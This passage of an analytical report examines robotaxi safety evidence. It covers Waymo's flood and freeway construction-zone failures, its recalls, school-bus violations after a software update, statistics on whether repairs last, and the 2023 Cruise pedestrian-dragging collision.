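Stopping before the water is much better for the car than driving in, but a stopped car can still be a hazard during a flood, when emergency crews and everyone else need the remaining lanes. Stopping on Oak Street could mean that Waymo had changed the software since April, or only that the street is a slower road, where the cars may always have stopped. If Waymo did make its cars more likely to stop, it may have replaced one kind of failure with a milder one.

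If a log sorted failures by cause, those in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco would all fall under "flooded road", as one new failure and two repeats. The blocked lane would count as new if the log instead sorted failures by what the car did. Either log would show that flooding was still causing failures seven months after the recall.

Waymo had tracked the November storm and reduced its fleet before the flooding, but the remaining cars still got caught in it. Five days later, it paused its whole Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. The forecast included an atmospheric river and unusually high tides, and the mayor had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A responsible human taxi company might also have paused service under those conditions.

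Before the recall, Waymo had already suspended its San Francisco service during a flash flood warning in December 2025, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. Pausing protects passengers, but it also means that the fleet gains little experience of severe storms and the crash figures contain little evidence about them. The human benchmark includes crashes on those days, which makes the comparison slightly too favourable to Waymo, though a few missed days can't explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

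### Waymo's case for carrying over to new cities

When it added Atlanta to its figures in June, Waymo (2026) said that its safety performance remained strong. In a post quoted by EVwire, the company called that performance "exceptionally robust" despite its expansion to airports and new cities.

Waymo checks the system against a set of safety criteria before each release. It also argues that if crash rates are then low on the road, this is evidence that the checks work, and that the same checks should give similar results in new areas. It adds that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light.

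For ordinary injury crashes, the city figures support this argument. Red-light runners and hidden pedestrians exist everywhere, so a car that has learned to avoid them in Phoenix should avoid many of them in Atlanta. Atlanta's rate wasn't far above those of the older cities, which suggests that learning doesn't start over in every new city.

The argument is weaker for rare conditions, because a low overall crash rate provides little evidence about events that hardly ever occurred while Waymo was measuring it. The system that drove into the water on a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio had passed the company's checks. Its excellent record elsewhere didn't indicate that it would fail there.

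In Atlanta, Waymo had both a low injury rate and a series of odd failures. *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions local reports of Waymos that passed stopped school buses, entered active crime scenes and stranded passengers in floodwater. Most such events would not show up in an injury rate, since they seldom hurt anyone.

But not all of these failures were local. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin as well as Atlanta, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's service in San Francisco had been open for more than three years when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the power cut as a test of the service. The city's floods came almost a year later. An unusual condition can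 therefore make the cars fail even on familiar streets.

Waymo uses much the same software in all its cities, so faults carry over along with skills. The earlier example of ten cities with no kinds of surprise in common is therefore too pessimistic for Waymo. Flooded roads caused problems for the cars in Texas, Georgia and California, and a real solution developed after one flood should help in all three states. Expansion probably matters more because it exposes the fleet to more kinds of weather, more often, than because each city has unique problems.

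Nobody outside the company can test this properly, because doing so would require a complete list of surprises in each city and the miles driven there. The public doesn't have a complete list or the mileage for San Antonio.

### Snow, ice and the cities opened in 2026

Waymo's latest safety figures don't cover the cities it opened in 2026, including Dallas, Houston and Nashville. All 271.3 million miles behind the headline results come from five other cities. The Nashville service covered 50 square miles by September.

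Injury crashes are too rare to show quickly whether Waymo's cars do worse in a new city. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles, a city would have only six or seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If the true rate there were twice as high, Waymo would have to drive about 14 million miles in the city to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It had not driven that far in Atlanta by June 2026. Reports of individual failures will usually reveal a problem sooner, but they can't show how common it is.

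Snow and ice are a larger gap in the evidence. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor the human benchmark includes snowy driving. The low crash rates are therefore not evidence either way about whether the cars can drive safely in snow.

Snow would be a demanding test of whether skills carry over, because it can hide lane markings and kerbs, cover sensors, and make a car take much longer to stop. People also drive differently in snow, so predictions of their behaviour that work on dry roads may fail. A car might recognise everything around it and still misjudge its grip, much as the car in San Antonio detected the water but made the wrong decision.

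Denver, one of the four cities Waymo was preparing in July 2026, has snowy winters, but even a large service there would produce injury statistics for snow very slowly. If one mile in twenty were on snow or ice, the cars would need to drive 280 million miles in Denver, more than the entire distance in Waymo's published record, to collect 14 million in those conditions. Waymo could also pause the service whenever snow is forecast, as it does for floods. The crash rate in Denver could then stay low without showing whether the cars can drive in snow, so it will be important to track how many snowy days they carry passengers on.

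## What happened when Waymo moved onto freeways?

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. This was a large change in the cars' driving conditions. Within a year, the cars had driven into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, Waymo had issued two recalls over the problem, and California had banned the cars from its freeways.

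Waymo's move onto freeways is the clearest test in the record of whether a new type of road brings new failures. Waymo started using freeways in places where its cars had already carried passengers for years, whereas in 2021 it changed its car and its main test city at about the same time.

Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, since they have no cross traffic, no traffic lights and almost no pedestrians. But a car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet every second, so it has much less time to correct a misreading. Stopping in the lane is often a tolerable response to confusion on a city street, but it is far more dangerous on a freeway.

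### Thirteen entries in the spring

On April 11, 2026, about five months after the freeway launch, a Waymo car drove past closure signs onto a ramp in Phoenix. This was the first such entry that Waymo reported to NHTSA. Five more followed on April 19, and Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the matter the next day.

The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so better information about scheduled roadworks could have prevented many entries into closed sections even if the cars got no better at reading closure signs.

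That first repair did not prevent the seven Bay Area entries of May 18, in which the cars drove between cones. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would fix only the first fault. A car with the second could identify the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid a nearby vehicle. The San Antonio car made a similar error when it detected floodwater and kept going.

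A passenger's account fits the second cause. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* recounts another account from May, in which a Waymo carrying a couple from San Francisco sped through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit (Wilkins, 2026).

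The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, citing the seven entries "and other events", so there may have been more than thirteen entries in total. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo reported the decision on June 12, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It was Waymo's second recall in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). None of the thirteen entries had led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

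### The June fix

When Waymo filed the recall, it told NHTSA only that the remedy would involve software improvements and additional operating procedures. In an amended report on July 2, it explained that the new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The first two changes addressed the two causes Waymo had identified, and the third would limit the harm if those changes failed.

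Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made its remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and finished on June 29. It began returning to freeways on June 25, presumably with cars that already had the update. The return seems to have been gradual, because on July 29 Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, still described the service as just restarting.

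This repair was more thorough than the one for flooding. Waymo had identified causes, changed the software to address them and updated every affected car. If the failure came back, it could not be because the remedy was only temporary.

### Eleven more in the autumn

The failure recurred, with Waymo's cars involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins, citing the company's second freeway recall (NHTSA filing 26E086), reports that these incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they handled them.

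Three days later, on November 9, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These are evidently the same three cars that California's DMV described as entering an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) dates that incident only to the week before its November 17 report.

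| Repair | What Waymo changed | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| After April 20 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures | Seven cars on May 18 |
| June 16 to 29 | Recognition of construction zones, their priority over other hazards, and speed inside them | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| November 6 | Software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on November 9 |

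The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The June update took 13 days to reach every car, so the November update may not have reached all the cars near Burlingame. A slow rollout doesn't explain why the June repair failed, at least for the fifth-generation cars.

Waymo's sixth-generation system complicates the comparison. Waymo told NHTSA that it limited the June recall to its fifth-generation system because its other cars could not drive on freeways without a human. Any sixth-generation car that entered a closed lane in the autumn was therefore new to driverless freeway service. If most of the autumn incidents involved such cars, Waymo may have fixed the old system and then introduced the same weakness with the new one.

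### The police traffic break and California's ban

The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol vehicles hold back all the traffic behind them so that the road ahead clears. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another driver filmed the attempt. Rivers adds that the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

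This looks like a novel failure, and freeways made it possible, because police rarely need a rolling roadblock on a city street. A car that treats slow vehicles as obstacles would normally go around them, but here it needed to recognize that the officers were driving slowly to keep everyone behind them. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only around construction zones, so it would not have helped unless the car had mistaken the traffic break for a construction zone.

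The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He told KQED that the latest incidents happened even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 entries, so the DMV was objecting partly because those measures had not stopped the problem.

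The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became public on November 17. Waymo said that day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and stressed that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit near Burlingame. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas. Miami and Austin had joined the three launch markets.

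Waymo filed its second freeway recall on November 19, along with a separate recall over officers' hand signals. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo attributed the cars' entries into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances and said it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

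### Did the June fix lower the rate?

Waymo does not appear to have published its freeway mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its cars entered closed lanes per freeway mile before or after the June fix.

Calendar time allows only a rough comparison. Waymo reported 13 entries in about six months of freeway service before the May pause, or 2.2 a month, and 11 in the four and a half months after June 25, or 2.4 a month. If we count from late July, when the service was still restarting, the later rate is about 3 a month.

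The rate per mile could still have fallen if the cars used freeways much more after the fix. It would have halved only if they drove more than twice as many freeway miles a month as before. That is possible, since freeway service had expanded beyond its original three markets by November. But Waymo's total driverless mileage barely grew between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the recalled fleet was only 16% larger in November than in June.

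Even the exact mileage might not settle the question. If the cars drove equally far on freeways before and after the fix, then with counts of 13 and 11, the true rate afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the earlier rate to double it. This range assumes that the entries were independent, but several clearly were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

If we instead count each day's entries in one region as a single episode, things got worse, from three episodes in the spring to possibly as many as nine in the autumn. The autumn count would be lower if some of the eight incidents before November 6 happened on the same day in the same region.

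Waymo listed no entries for more than three months after June 25, then 11 in 40 days. If the autumn incidents made up nine separate episodes and the daily rate was constant, the chance of all nine starting so late would be less than 1 in 5,000, even counting only from July 29. Something probably changed around October. Waymo may have expanded freeway driving, introduced the sixth-generation cars or released an update that weakened the June fix. It may also have searched its logs only from October 1, in which case there may have been summer incidents that it did not list.

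### A hazard that resisted repair, or an early stage of learning?

The case against Waymo is that closed lanes are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway. Road crews mark them with signs, cones and lights, and often schedule the work in advance. Paoletto notes that Waymo expands in steps, from trials on closed courses to phased testing on public roads. Its trouble with closed lanes got through that process and continued after a repair aimed at the causes Waymo had named. If experience steadily removed failures, a known failure should not have recurred after its repair.

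Waymo considers the recalls a normal part of refining its system as it moves into more complex conditions. Its cars had been carrying the public on freeways for only a year, and none of the 24 reported entries caused a collision or an injury. The company restricted freeway driving the day after the April 19 entries and again the day after those of May 18, before deciding on a recall. It also extended the November pause to states whose regulators had not ordered one. Finding a fault and withdrawing the cars before anyone gets hurt is arguably the right way to learn.

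The absence of injuries is only limited evidence of safety. With no collisions in 24 entries, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 12%. The uncertainty is even greater because cars that entered the same zone on the same day faced similar conditions. Waymo was also putting other people at risk while it learned. During testing, a specialist in the driver's seat could have taken over before the car reached the cones, but in driverless service the construction workers depended on the car to correct its own mistake.

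The two readings are easier to reconcile if "closed freeway lane" covers several different situations. Cones can close a lane, shift it sideways or guide traffic between two rows, and the car has to infer which arrangement it faces from the spacing of the cones, the signs and what other drivers are doing. Koopman warned about this problem of familiar objects combining in ways that require different responses. The June software may have improved how the car handles some layouts but not others. If so, Waymo was learning, but far too slowly for a hazard this common.

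Most of the freeway failures were repeats. If we add the traffic break to the 24 closed-lane entries and sort those entries into missed ramp signs and misread lane closures, the traffic break is the only failure of its kind among 25. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then 1/25, or 4%. Counting each day's entries as one event leaves at most 13 events and raises the estimate to at least 1/13, or about 8%. Both figures are probably too low, because a recall usually follows a repeated failure, while a strange one-off without a crash may never become public. A fuller description of the eight incidents before November 6 might also split them into more kinds.

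Freeways brought new failures, but the public record contains only a few kinds. More seriously, Waymo could not reliably prevent a kind of failure it already knew about. More miles alone would not solve that problem, because the cars had already encountered the hazard many times.

### What Waymo must do to return

The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo can still gather freeway experience because it continues to test with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Those tests could show whether new software handles closures better, but California no longer collects the disengagement reports that would have made some of the specialists' takeovers public.

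Rivers reported that, as of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways. Waymo had not announced a return by early December. The withdrawal prevents further entries, but the June fix seemed to work for three months, so the eventual remedy will need a long period back on freeways before anyone can judge it.

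## Do software updates remove failures for good?

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent this. An update can also cause a new failure, called a regression. Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest public example because the company traced the fault to a single release.

### How an update sent cars past school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from holding up public buses, school buses and other vehicles the company calls priority vehicles. According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, this feature did not cause cars to fail to wait for school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

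The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

The fault appeared only when the new predictions and the older feature interacted beside a stopped school bus. The new predictions may well have been better on average, and the older feature had worked until then, so testing either one alone could have missed the fault. A system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features that might interact, and a change to one feature could disrupt how it works with any of the other 99.

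The first event that Waymo knows of came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause, and on October 30 its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix ahead of the next regular update. The fix reached the cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, dated from September 25 to November 14, but to no collisions. On December 2 its Safety Board decided to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

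In October 2025 NHTSA said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles, which is about how often Waymo's cars are in injury crashes. There were presumably other violations that weren't cited.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, before Waymo chose its fix. The investigation followed an incident in Atlanta in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus and past its extended stop arm, close to students getting off. Given how far the fleet drives, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

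### The violations that followed the fix

The school district in Austin wrote to Waymo in November 2025 about 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one of them, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, since the rollout took 12 days.

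The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students commonly travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA official Topka asked the company on November 24 whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

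For a few weeks, the numbers seemed to support Waymo. The district's count had reached only 20 when Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) appeared on January 6, though schools had been closed for part of that time. Further incidents followed in Austin on January 12 and 14, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining both, along with similar incidents in the district, and has not yet determined the probable cause.

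On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, not a finding that it failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total number of violations confidential.

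Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had lowered the rate, because the period after it was much longer. From November 17 to the end of March, the fleet drove at least 60 million miles, more than three times as far as it had driven with the faulty software. If the fix had changed nothing, we would expect about three-quarters of the incidents up to March to have come after it. A bare majority would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by about 70%, while nine in ten would mean that it had more than doubled. This rough comparison ignores school holidays and differences between cities, but it shows that we need the confidential count to judge whether the fix worked.

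Even on the more charitable reading, violations continued after the fix. If NHTSA counted the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, then for later incidents to be the majority, there must have been at least 13 of them.

The later incidents may have had different causes. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo about any car that passed a bus while the bus was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or at any time while its stop arm was out. Waymo's fix mainly addressed one cause, in which the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way, although the release included other improvements around school buses. A car could also pass a bus because the software detected the stop arm too late or wrongly determined that the bus had finished. If the later incidents had causes like these, the update may have permanently removed the fault it targeted but left others that lead to the same behavior.

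Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026. If so, later updates may have stopped the violations, which the first update did not do. But a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known event. Press reports in November 2026 still gave the Austin total as 19, the district's figure from a year earlier, so that number doesn't show whether the violations stopped.

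### The officer who was hidden from view

In November 2026 Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars because a car that has stopped for an officer's hand signal may not stay stopped, according to a summary of NHTSA's notice by the Chinese news outlet 界面 in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The recall covers cars with software older than an update of September 17, 2026. Waymo finished installing the remedy on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

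A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the officer is still there and that the instruction still applies. Waymo's software apparently did not always keep following the instruction once the officer was hidden. The fault resembles the one at school buses, where the car also stopped correctly and then moved too soon. The school-bus repair might have prevented this collision too if it had made the cars better at waiting until someone released them, but it seems to have been narrower than that.

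In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the car site InsideEVs, Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following. He expects companies to solve the many awkward cases one at a time, "recall by recall". His own experience suggests that this need not be the only way to learn. When he first met a police traffic break on a California freeway, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because he could guess what the police wanted. A driving system with that kind of general understanding would need far fewer repairs.

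### Eight recalls since February 2024

Waymo's three earliest recalls in this period all followed collisions with objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along a centre turning lane, and the pickup hung at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later. Nobody was hurt in either collision. The software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed at such an angle would move.

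The second recall began in a Phoenix alley on May 21, 2024, when an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed. As NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains, such a collision required four things to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
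- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Within 16 days, Waymo had changed both the software and the map, so that either change might prevent a repeat even if the other failed.

Gates and chains were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, again without injuries. Some resulted from how the car detected the barrier, and others from how it responded. Waymo improved the software in stages, ending with a release dated November 7, 2024, which it said "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. The last of the 16 happened on December 11, about two weeks before every car had that release.

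| First filed | Vehicles | Trigger | Type | Since the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Rare object | No second recall |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Rare object | No second recall |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Repeat of a known kind | No second recall |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Changed software | More violations and a federal query |
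| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into floodwater | New domain | More cars in trouble in floods |
| June 2026 (amended report July 2) | 3,871 | At least 13 entries into freeway construction zones | New domain | 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Those 11 closed-lane incidents | Repeat of a known kind | No final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car stopped following an officer hidden from view | Rare object | Too early to tell |

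Several of these labels are debatable. Utility poles are common, and only the combination of pole, map and low score was rare. An officer disappearing behind something is also a rare combination of common elements. The flood could have happened in any city with heavy rain. But no way of sorting the eight recalls puts them all under one label, so neither expansion nor careless updating can explain them all.

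The recalls also differ in which software versions they cover. The school-bus filing covers only releases from August 20 to November 5, 2025. The filings for the towed pickup, the pole, the gates, the flood and the first construction-zone recall all go back to March 17, 2022. That fits the idea that these weaknesses were there from the start and showed up only in particular situations, though Waymo may simply have used that date to include every earlier version. If the weaknesses were there from the start, far fewer recalls came from updates that broke something than from old faults that nobody had found.

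### What eight recalls can show

The fleet had two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026, but it also drove more each year. It covered about 40 million rider-only miles in 2024, about 120 million in 2025 and, if it kept up its pace of 50 million a quarter, about 180 million in the first 11 months of 2026. If the rate of recalls per mile had stayed constant, the eight recalls would have split into about one, three and four over the three years. If the rate had halved every year, they would have split into roughly two, three and three. The actual split fits both about equally well, so the recall counts don't show whether the fleet is improving.

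The recalls are a poor measure of how many kinds of failure remain, because the estimate depends on how they are grouped. If the two closed-lane recalls are one kind and the other six are each a different kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next recall will be of a new kind is 75%. Grouping the pole with the gates, as stationary obstacles, lowers it to 50%. Then grouping the school buses with the hand signals, as cases of setting off too soon, lowers it to 25%. The estimate is also biased upward, because a single recall can cover many repeats of the same failure.

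Individual repairs are a little easier to judge. Waymo had driven only about 10 million rider-only miles when its cars hit the towed pickup, and it has driven roughly 340 million since. If the repair had done nothing and the rate of such episodes per mile had stayed the same, the chance that the only one came so early would be about 3%. For the utility pole, the chance is about 6%. Both figures assume that another similar collision would have come to light, probably through a second recall. They are modest evidence that some updates remove a failure for good.

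The repairs that appear to have lasted were for cases where the car misjudged an object and hit it. The failures that returned were more often conflicts between two priorities, such as staying behind a school bus or getting out of its way, and respecting a line of cones or avoiding a hazard in the next lane. A company can't fix such a conflict just by giving one priority more weight, because the car may then give the other too little. A Waymo that put less weight on keeping traffic moving would wait longer for school buses but might hold up more city buses. Both groups include so few recalls that the difference between them could be a coincidence.

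### How a failure becomes a recall

The list also depends on what Waymo and NHTSA classify as a safety defect. Waymo had updated all its cars against the towed-pickup fault by January 12, 2024, and considered the situation exceptionally rare and the collisions minor. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates between December 15 and February 7. Its Safety Board decided to file a recall only after weighing the points NHTSA had raised. Without those talks, Waymo might have treated the fix as a routine software update.

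The gates recall took much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 13, 2024, after reports of robotaxis hitting gates and chains or apparently breaking traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). Waymo said it had already identified the problem by then and was working on updates. It filed the recall on May 12, 2025, more than four months after the faulty software was off the road. The utility-pole recall took 20 days from collision to filing, but NHTSA had begun looking into crashes with stationary objects eight days before that collision.

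The threshold for filing a recall may have dropped since then. The first three recalls all followed collisions, but Waymo reported no collision in four of the five since. The flood recall followed a single event with nobody in the car. Part of the rise in 2026 could therefore reflect a more cautious company or a more demanding regulator rather than more failures.

Repeat failures are especially likely to be missing from the list of recalls. Waymo issued no second flood recall after the later floods, and the school-bus violations after November 2025 have so far led only to a query from NHTSA. The agency can follow a query with a demand for a new or wider recall. If it does so here, three of Waymo's nine recalls will be for failures the company already knew about.

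## How bad are the rare failures, and do they strike many cars at once?

A count of crashes or recalls gives every event the same weight, whether a car scrapes a gate or maims somebody. It also doesn't show whether a hundred failures were spread over a year or happened in one evening. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi caused the best-documented severe injury. The clearest case of many cars failing together came in December 2025, when part of San Francisco lost power.

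### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the collision in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in downtown San Francisco. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

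The robotaxi had detected her half a minute earlier and correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted where she and the Nissan would go and checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
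| 0.25 before | The robotaxi, travelling at 19 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Two errors led to the dragging. Cruise's software selected its response to a collision partly by which side of the car was hit. It had lost accurate track of the woman, so it classified a frontal impact as a side impact and ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software determined that the car still had to move over.

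A camera on the left side of the car had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them. The car stopped when it did because one rear wheel had turned at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### Could a better driver have avoided it?

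Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to stop, but the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, and Koopman points out that companies advertise that their cars react faster than humans. The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in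 a crosswalk.

Whichever view of the first impact is right, the dragging was avoidable. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging entirely. He suspects Cruise made its cars quick to clear the road because the city had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

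According to Koopman, Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such a collision. The exact sequence was certainly rare, but engineers don't need to foresee it to give a car a simple rule, such as staying still after hitting something that might be a person.

### The safety figures Cruise had published

In April 2023, Cruise (2023) reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise later raised these figures to 65% and 74% (PR Newswire, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*). The study behind the new figures came out on September 27, five days before the October 2 collision, according to UMTRI (2023), the University of Michigan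 institute that led it.

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* counts 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury over 5.6 million monitored miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco, or 11.8 per million miles. At a rate 74% lower, Cruise's cars would have about 15 such crashes in five million miles, roughly the distance they had driven by October. Adding the October 2 collision would change the reduction only from 74% to 72%, because a crash that calls for a medical check counts the same as one that nearly kills somebody.

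The figures were also unlikely to reveal the defect. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have at least a 90% chance of driving a million miles without such a collision, and a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million. The recall covers driverless software dating back to October 2021, so the defect was apparently present throughout the million miles that Cruise advertised.

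A defect that rare doesn't necessarily make a fleet worse than human drivers. Waymo's benchmark implies that people have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so Cruise's defect might have added crashes at 5% to 47% of the human rate. This comparison is rough, because the defect's rate counts collisions that risk serious injury, and some of those may not injure anyone seriously. The same defect would cause more of these collisions in a larger fleet. If a fleet drove 200 million miles a year, as Waymo's now does, it would have between two and 20 of them a year.

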